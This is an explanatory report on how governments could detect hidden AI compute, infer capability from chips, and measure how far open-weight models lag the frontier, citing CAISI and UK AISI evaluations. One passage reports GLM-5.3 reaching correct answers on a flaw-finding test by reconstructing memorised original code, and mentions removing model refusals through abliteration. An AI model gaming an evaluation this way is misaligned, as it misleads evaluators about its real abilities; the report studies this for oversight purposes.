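| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar ones |

The 10 MW limit is based on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer (2025) trained a program to classify satellite images. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers without knowing roughly where to look, since the buildings can be too generic. Read cautiously, the evidence suggests that analysts can recognise a data center above 10 MW once they have a reason to examine the site.

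By the standards of the leading developers, 10,000 H100-equivalents is tiny. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 1.475 million. A secret project on that scale would need either a site far above the detection limit or many sites below it. Developers have already trained models across several data centers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a case in which 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each work together on one training run. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a determined state could afford this even if splitting the work added 30% to the cost.

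Deliberate concealment also raises the size a single site could reach without being detected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they stress that this estimate is very uncertain and that hiding a site at the top of the range would be difficult. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents is only about 7% of Colossus 2, so a company trying to get ahead of its competitors would gain little from a hidden site of that size. The greater worry is a group that needs only to reproduce what the leaders could do a year or two earlier. How few chips that takes depends on how closely compute tracks capability.

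### Counting chips

A state can also count the chips that manufacturers sell and try to find out where they went. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for buildings, because fewer than 20 plants can make the chips, while hundreds or thousands of data centers are large enough to need checking and most of them contain no AI chips. They still recommend doing both.

In the public version of this accounting, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from AI computing among chip models, then uses estimated prices to calculate how many chips Nvidia shipped. Epoch AI checks the result against Nvidia's statement that it shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one through October 2025. It then assigns the chips to owners, using Nvidia's repeated statements that its four or five largest customers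 bring in about half of its data-center revenue, along with financial analysts' estimates of each customer's share. It checks whether those shares are plausible against the customers' own investment figures. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten use this data to estimate an upper limit on hidden capacity. Of 20.2 million AI chips, the institute had traced 15.7 million to a named company. Chinese buyers, counted as one group, had 1.12 million of the rest, and a mixed category of other owners had 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for, so a million is their rough upper bound on its size.

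The bound rules out a secret project several times larger than any publicly known one, but not one as large as today's biggest sites, such as the Stargate site in Abilene, which has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. The bound is also not evidence that a hidden cluster exists. A cluster would reach the limit only if someone gathered every missing chip in one place, and most chips in the mixed category probably belong to small cloud companies that have attracted little attention.

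The figure of one million is also a judgment about what further tracing would find, and errors in this kind of accounting can be just as large. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute found that it had inflated the mixed category by about a million H100-equivalents by failing to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips. The count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google-designed AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

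More importantly, a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not where they are or what they are used for. A listed company could run an undisclosed cluster using only chips from the 15.7 million that count as traced. Chips also change hands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Many of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia, so tracing a chip to such a company doesn't prove that it is still there.

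### What a government can add

Researchers depend heavily on old satellite images, because a new, sharp one can cost several thousand dollars. A government can afford to photograph a suspicious site every week, and some governments have their own satellites. A government can also send an airplane or an inspector to a site at home, but it needs permission to fly an airplane over another country. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and infrared images to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

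Electricity records also help a state find sites within its borders. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data center draws a high and steady load around the clock. A utility will notice a customer that draws 10 MW, but it can't tell from the meter alone what the customer does. Cryptocurrency mines, of which Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 in the United States, also run continuously, as do smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining meter readings with images, because a building that looks ordinary may use far more power than its appearance suggests. In Memphis, the local utility had marked two substations for Colossus on a satellite image, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. Later images showed a third about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility's announcement matched that figure.

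A state cannot read electricity meters in another country, but it can look for the power lines that supply large computing sites. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that even public satellite images show the lines that feed aluminum smelters, which need about as much electricity as a large data center. They think it unlikely that any large data center currently gets its power through buried lines.

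Trade records can reveal chips that sales figures miss. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Researchers found this gap in trade totals, but a customs service can also examine individual declarations and open crates, and investigators with a court order can trace payments through banks. In 2026 US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion.

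The United States could go further and require chip designers, distributors and server makers to hand over several years of sales records, as Scher and colleagues propose for an international agreement. This would replace estimates based on revenue with records of orders. The disclosure would be compulsory and would come mostly from suppliers, but Google, which designs chips for its own use, would be reporting on itself. It is not publicly known whether the US government already has such a count of foreign compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the "hope" that the government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

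A country with no leading AI developer and no chip industry can still buy satellite images and compare trade figures. If it hosts data centers, as Malaysia does, it also has their permits and electricity meter readings. But it cannot force Nvidia to disclose its orders, so it will know little more about sites in other countries than the public does.

Even a complete map of buildings would miss some large AI projects, because many developers rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use, as Epoch AI points out, and their arrangements with cloud companies for specific sites are often secret. Even for Google's own data center in Omaha, the directory marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". A new project could start inside a data center that has been on the map for years without changing anything outside the building. To find it, a government would need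 to know who was renting the chips. The ChinaTalk analysts want "Know Your Customer" rules, which require a company to identify its clients. A state could then learn about a developer from the cloud company it rents from, unless the two are the same company, as at Google.

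## How much does computing power reveal about capability?

Outsiders can infer an AI model's capability from chips only in two steps. They first estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train the model, and can usually get this right to within about a factor of ten. They then estimate what the model can do from its training compute. This second estimate is less reliable, and it gets worse as developers learn to do more with the same hardware.

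### From chips to training compute

The first step is a multiplication:

Training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

Take a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose that the owner gives the whole site to one training run for 90 days, and that the chips achieve 40% of their peak. The run then uses about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same assumptions give these figures for other sizes:

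| H100-equivalents | Compute in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Under 3 hours |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 35 hours |
| 10,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146 days |

The last column uses 10²⁵ FLOP because the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The most powerful models of 2024 used roughly that much, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, near the limit of satellite detection, would reach the threshold in about two weeks, while a site with 1,000, and cooling equipment like a hospital's, would need about five months. The EU's threshold therefore covers projects that satellites could easily miss.

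The 40% is a reasonable guess. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for Llama 3, a large open-weight model of 2024, but it trained that model in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips have a higher peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and that peak is harder to approach, so 40% may be too high. An estimate based on satellite images could also be off by a factor of 1.4 because of errors about the power, almost three because of errors about the chip generation, and perhaps two because of errors about the length of the run. If all three errors ran in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of nearly eight.

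The upper limit is more certain than the estimate because no chip can exceed its peak speed. For example, 100,000 H100s can perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁷ 8-bit operations in 90 days.

### Tenants and workloads

A site that could hold a large training run may never have hosted one, and its tenants are often secret. If ten customers each used a tenth of the 100,000-chip site, each could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The building would look the same as if one customer had used the whole site to train a single model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

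Even a data center's only tenant divides its chips among several jobs. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving users and $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of the $5 billion. An observer who assumed that all of OpenAI's chips were training its next model would have overestimated that model's training compute several times over.

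Developers can also shift chips between customers and research with little outward sign. If a company moved half its chips from customers to research, the site would draw about as much power as before. Customers might notice slower service or tighter usage limits, but ordinary shortages have the same effects. Measuring electricity use more closely has limited value. Wasil, Reed and colleagues think that energy readings may reveal only large violations of a treaty limit. In much modern training, the model attempts problems and learns from its successes, and during those attempts the chips do much the same work as when the model answers customers.

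### From training compute to ability

Training compute can be used to estimate a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. For a standard language model, training compute is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that a fixed compute budget gives the best result with about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, the run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with about 2.2 trillion weights on 45 trillion tokens.

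Within one family of models, the error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as compute rises. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how staff predicted the finished model's error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI could do this because it had measured the relationship between compute and error in its own models. An outsider has to estimate that relationship from published methods, which may be years behind what a company uses. A low prediction error also doesn't show whether a model can do a specific task, such as hacking into a bank.

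The compute limits proposed for international agreements show how loosely compute is tied to danger. Of the four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the one by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. Some of that thousandfold gap comes from differences in tolerance for risk. The run on 100,000 chips, at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would exceed the two lower limits but not the higher one. The two proposals with the higher limit would probably forbid the site anyway, because they also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, and the site's peak is about 2 × 10²⁰.

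#### Better algorithms

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the gain was about fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months.

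At those two rates, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need between 20 and 27 months to match what the leader can train today. A hidden 10,000-chip site that started now could therefore repeat today's 100,000-chip run roughly between mid-2028 and early 2029, if its owner kept up with the best methods.

It might take longer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small experiments and could account for only a small part of the progress that Ho and colleagues had measured. They attribute most of the progress to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with compute. Small models have therefore improved much more slowly than the average suggests. A modest hidden project may benefit less from new methods than a company with a million chips.

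#### Distillation

A follower can save compute by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares two ways of training the same open-weight model of 32 billion weights. After practicing on problems for more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47% on a US mathematics competition for high-school students. When trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, DeepSeek's own much larger model, it scored 72.6%, and the training took far less compute.

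Anyone counting only the operations used to train the smaller model would have greatly underestimated its ability, much of which came from compute already used for R1. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more large-scale training. Distillation distorts estimates of followers more than estimates of leaders. A government can't assume that a group with few chips is far behind if it can query a leading model.

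#### AI that chooses the experiments

For the leading companies, the greater uncertainty is how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic's fourfold gain in staff productivity does not by itself get more out of each chip, because a faster programmer still has to wait for experiments to finish. An AI system that chose better experiments would get more out of each chip. It is unclear how close the companies are to having such a system, but METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

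A developer with such a system could learn more from the experiments it runs on its existing chips, and most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The developer's models would then improve faster with no new building, chip order or power line for a foreign government to notice. The estimates of algorithmic progress may not capture this, because they cover years when people chose nearly all the experiments.

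### Finding out who runs what

A state can fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to disclose facts such as where a chip is and who rents it. In the United States, most of the rules under discussion come from export control, and their main purpose is to keep advanced chips from China.

#### Chip location checks

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a location check in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with an authenticated identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. Satellite positioning would be simpler, but its signals don't get through data-center walls and are easy to fake.

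*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares such checks with video inspections, inventory software and other methods. It recommends a central system of signals, with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET thinks this would be affordable but warns of significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects the system to produce leads about smuggling rather than a reliable record of where every chip is.

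The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips abroad. The House Rules Committee (2026) published a version in June as a proposed amendment. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism on advanced chips sent to or moved within a foreign country, so that officials could verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. An earlier version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, let the department choose the mechanism and counted periodic site audits as sufficient. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a site with notice of an audit can move its chips beforehand. The March text also allowed but did not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip.

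The industry has given mixed signals about whether the checks would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could do it. The representatives never put this in writing. In November, negotiators were considering the bill for the annual defense package. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but the short report doesn't name this bill.

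The act would cover chips abroad, so it would provide no new information about Colossus 2 or other sites in the United States. It also wouldn't reveal what workloads the chips run. Wasil, Reed and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, a chip that automatically reports unauthorised use, but it would require more research and an agreement with the manufacturers.

#### The remote access rule

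Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions this way.

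The rule took effect on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

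That is much less than satellites can detect. At 40% use, 760 H100s would need a little over six months to perform 10²⁵ operations. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several networked sites, because the rule counts linked data centers together. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license.

This rule produces information as a by-product. A license application names the customer, but a Chinese developer could rent through a front company, and a supplier that doesn't know who the real customer is has no reason to apply. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), so a customer also has a motive to describe its work as a recommendation system.

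A second part of the rule may reveal more about American companies. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US if they file monthly reports. If an American developer expands in one of those countries, BIS should find out within weeks.

#### Reports from cloud companies

US reporting requirements were once broader. The 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. The order also led the Commerce Department to propose, in January 2024, that US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking.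 ChinaTalk's analysts have called for "Know Your Customer" rules, which suggests that nothing equivalent has replaced the order.

| Measure | What it requires | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | A way to check whether an exported chip has been diverted | Companies that export advanced chips or move them abroad | Under negotiation in Congress |
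| Remote access rule | A license where a data center gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100-equivalents | Chip suppliers and data-center operators that know of the use | In force; open to comment until January 19, 2027 |
| Five-country license | A license, or monthly reports where the user has US headquarters | Companies that send advanced chips to the five countries | In force, as part of the same rule |
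| 2023 executive order | Reports on very large clusters | The clusters' owners | Revoked in January 2025 |

Even if cloud companies again had a duty to report, they would not be fully independent sources. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also build AI models. They also have a financial stake in their largest customers, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If Google Cloud reported on Google DeepMind's training, one part of the company would be reporting on another. Such reports are most useful when they cover outsiders, such as a little-known customer that suddenly rents 20,000 chips. To avoid a similar conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks. An auditor could also compare cloud companies' billing records with their reports. Electricity suppliers and chip makers can help check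 the reported totals, but not the customers' names.

### Ceilings and suspects

Compute evidence is most useful for ruling projects out. A group with access to 10,000 H100-equivalents can't have trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in the past year, even if every chip ran at peak speed the whole time. If someone claims that such a group has matched the largest training runs from scratch, officials can dismiss the claim or ask whether the group copied another developer's model. The limit applies only to the number of operations, so good algorithms or distillation could still bring the group closer to the leaders than its computing power suggests.

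States can also use computing power to list the sites where a dangerous AI system could be developed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023. Most are unlikely to be full of AI chips, and the cost of such chips shortens the list further. Epoch AI's model puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $5.5 billion. Few organisations can spend that much without leaving financial records. But as algorithms lower the compute needed for a dangerous ability, smaller sites join the list, and it becomes too long for an agency to investigate site by site. At a threshold of 0.1 MW, enough for roughly 100 H100s, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers.

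A chip count does not show which developer has built a dangerous system. Two companies with the same chips may have different algorithms and different unreleased models, and one may be using its chips mainly to serve customers.

Any government can calculate these ceilings from public data, but the license applications and monthly reports go to the US government. A country that hosts data centers, such as Malaysia, could require their operators to name large tenants. A country with neither developers nor data centers would have to ask a country that has one or the other for information.

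## What do tests of open-weight models show about the frontier?

Tests of open-weight models show roughly what the frontier could do four to eight months earlier. That range comes from American and British government tests published between May and July 2026. The delay, called the capability lag, is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later model that matches it. A government can test an open-weight model without asking anyone. But measuring the lag also requires testing closed models, and the best measurements so far relied on help from the closed models' developers.

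### A test no developer can refuse

A government can run an open-weight model on machines it controls. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on June 16, 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on the center's own cloud-based servers. They sent no queries to Z.ai, so the company couldn't see the questions, close the testers' account or serve them a more cautious version.

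The copy also stays the same, so testers can return to it months later with better tools. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals through further training or an editing technique called abliteration. A government that tests the altered model learns what a criminal with the same download could do. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place. This probably made little difference to the hacking results, because the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

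Testers who run a model themselves can also make a strong model look weak by using a bad setting. CAISI therefore checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without prompt wording that Z.ai supplied.

The cost of testing is modest for a government. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developer's listed prices, and about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5. Japan hosts no leading developer, but its AI Safety Institute has tested the next model, GLM-5.3. In an evaluation published on October 30, the institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超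 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

On May 1, 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are the scores for DeepSeek and two closed American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6:

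| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real faults in public software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Solve expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
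| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve high-school competition problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve high-school competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve high-school competition problems | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The questions on the two held-out benchmarks are private. CAISI built one of them, PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied the puzzles for the other, ARC-AGI-2, and a few outside parties may have seen those puzzles.

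The software engineering results show why private questions might matter. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by seven percentage points on the public test and by 34 on the private PortBench. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had almost the same pair of scores as DeepSeek, 73% and 41%, so the wider gap does not show that DeepSeek had trained on the public questions. The mathematics tests can hardly separate the models any more, because every model in the table scored above 90%.

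Many of the tasks require a model to work as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many steps. A model given longer to work usually solves more, so CAISI set the same budget for all models, measured in weighted tokens:

Weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

The total counts a passage again each time the model rereads it. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens, receives a million new ones and processes 10 million in total, it uses 630,000 weighted tokens. The limit was one million for each PortBench or hacking task and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. A common limit makes the comparison fair, but a patient attacker could use more tokens.

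#### From test scores to ability

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from exam research called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task from the record of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

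A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Its odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, are e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points multiply the odds by three. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800, a difference of 460 points:

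3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task were therefore about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and about 58% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves a tenth of the time. The 12.5 is approximate, because CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a tenfold increase per 400 points, which would make the factor about 14.

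The lag is the time between a model's release and that of an older American model with about the same ability. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the older model was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, so its odds of solving a given task were about three times V4 Pro's.

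### Objections to CAISI's method

When an American agency reports that a Chinese model lags, some readers will suspect that it chose the tests to get that result. CAISI says that it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, and that it reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score to rule out errors in running the model. This answers the suspicion for the eight-month estimate, but not for one of the charts, which shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged. Outsiders also can't rerun PortBench, because it is useful only while it stays private.

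A more technical problem is that the single ability score depends on the mix of tests. The formula assumes that a stronger model's odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task. But DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and still finished 199 points behind, because its losses on the other tests were larger. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, so abstract reasoning, with one test, counted as much as mathematics, with three.

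*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is useful only for comparing models from a particular period. A test can't rank models once most of them score 95%, and a test hard enough for today's models may have been far too hard for those of two years ago. CAISI partly deals with this by keeping older benchmarks in the calculation and linking them to newer ones through models tested on both. The links are less reliable when fewer models have been tested on both.

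Memorisation affects any test built from public material. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. The model could look for the flaws by comparing the altered code with the original it remembered. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the knowledge is already in the weights. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation doesn't necessarily give open models an advantage in comparisons. But it does make a high score weaker evidence that a model could find unknown flaws.

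### Two more Chinese models

CAISI found a shorter lag when it tested GLM-5.2 than when it tested DeepSeek. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at coding, but on the private PortBench it scored 42%, well below Opus 4.6's 60%.

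GLM-5.2 was furthest behind on the hardest work. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. The two models were almost level on competition mathematics.

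UK AISI tested only hacking, using two kinds of task. It first gave the models 70 short problems at four levels of difficulty. A technically minded beginner could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest require ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per problem and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level as closed models released four months earlier.

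The longer test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short problems. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track of what it's doing in a long task.

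The institute's range of four to seven months covers both kinds of task. It had estimated from internal tests that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' full ability because it did no special elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform at its best.

Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, while the weights were still private. They reported that they could run only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. In their assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models scored 76%, according to The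 Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In the simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed every step in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that, once inside, it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself. The simulation has no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of whether Kimi K3 could attack a bank or a ministry.

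### Why the official figures differ

Most of the disagreement between the official figures disappears when the testers are measuring the same thing:

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
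| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier in hacking. They used partly different tests and budgets, so the agreement is reassuring. The longer lags come from tests of other abilities, longer tasks or a weaker model. CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months to six, but this change is harder to interpret because the GLM-5.2 assessment no longer included an abstract-reasoning test on which DeepSeek had done badly.

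Estimates from outside government also vary. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that put the general lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months.

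The Decoder covered CAISI's report on DeepSeek under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*, two months before UK AISI described a narrowing gap. Both could be right, even about the same models. If the leaders speed up, a follower can stay six months behind, or even shorten its lag slightly, while the difference in ability grows. The lag in months measures how long defenders have, but not how much the leaders gained in that time.

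### The lag as a warning

Officials can use the lag to forecast when a dangerous ability will spread. If a closed model acquires one, they can expect a freely downloadable model to have it within perhaps four to eight months, and can spend that time repairing software. UK AISI presents its results mainly as this kind of forecast. Officials can make the forecast only if somebody has already noticed the ability in the closed model.

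A government without access to the closed models would want to reason in the other direction, from an open model's score to the frontier. DeepSeek's score of 800 gave a firm lower limit, since GPT-5 had reached about that level eight months before. To estimate the frontier itself, the government would also need to know how fast it advances. The frontier rose about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 58 a month. Adding eight months of gains at that rate to 800 gives the right answer, roughly 1260. But the rate is known only because CAISI had tested the closed models.

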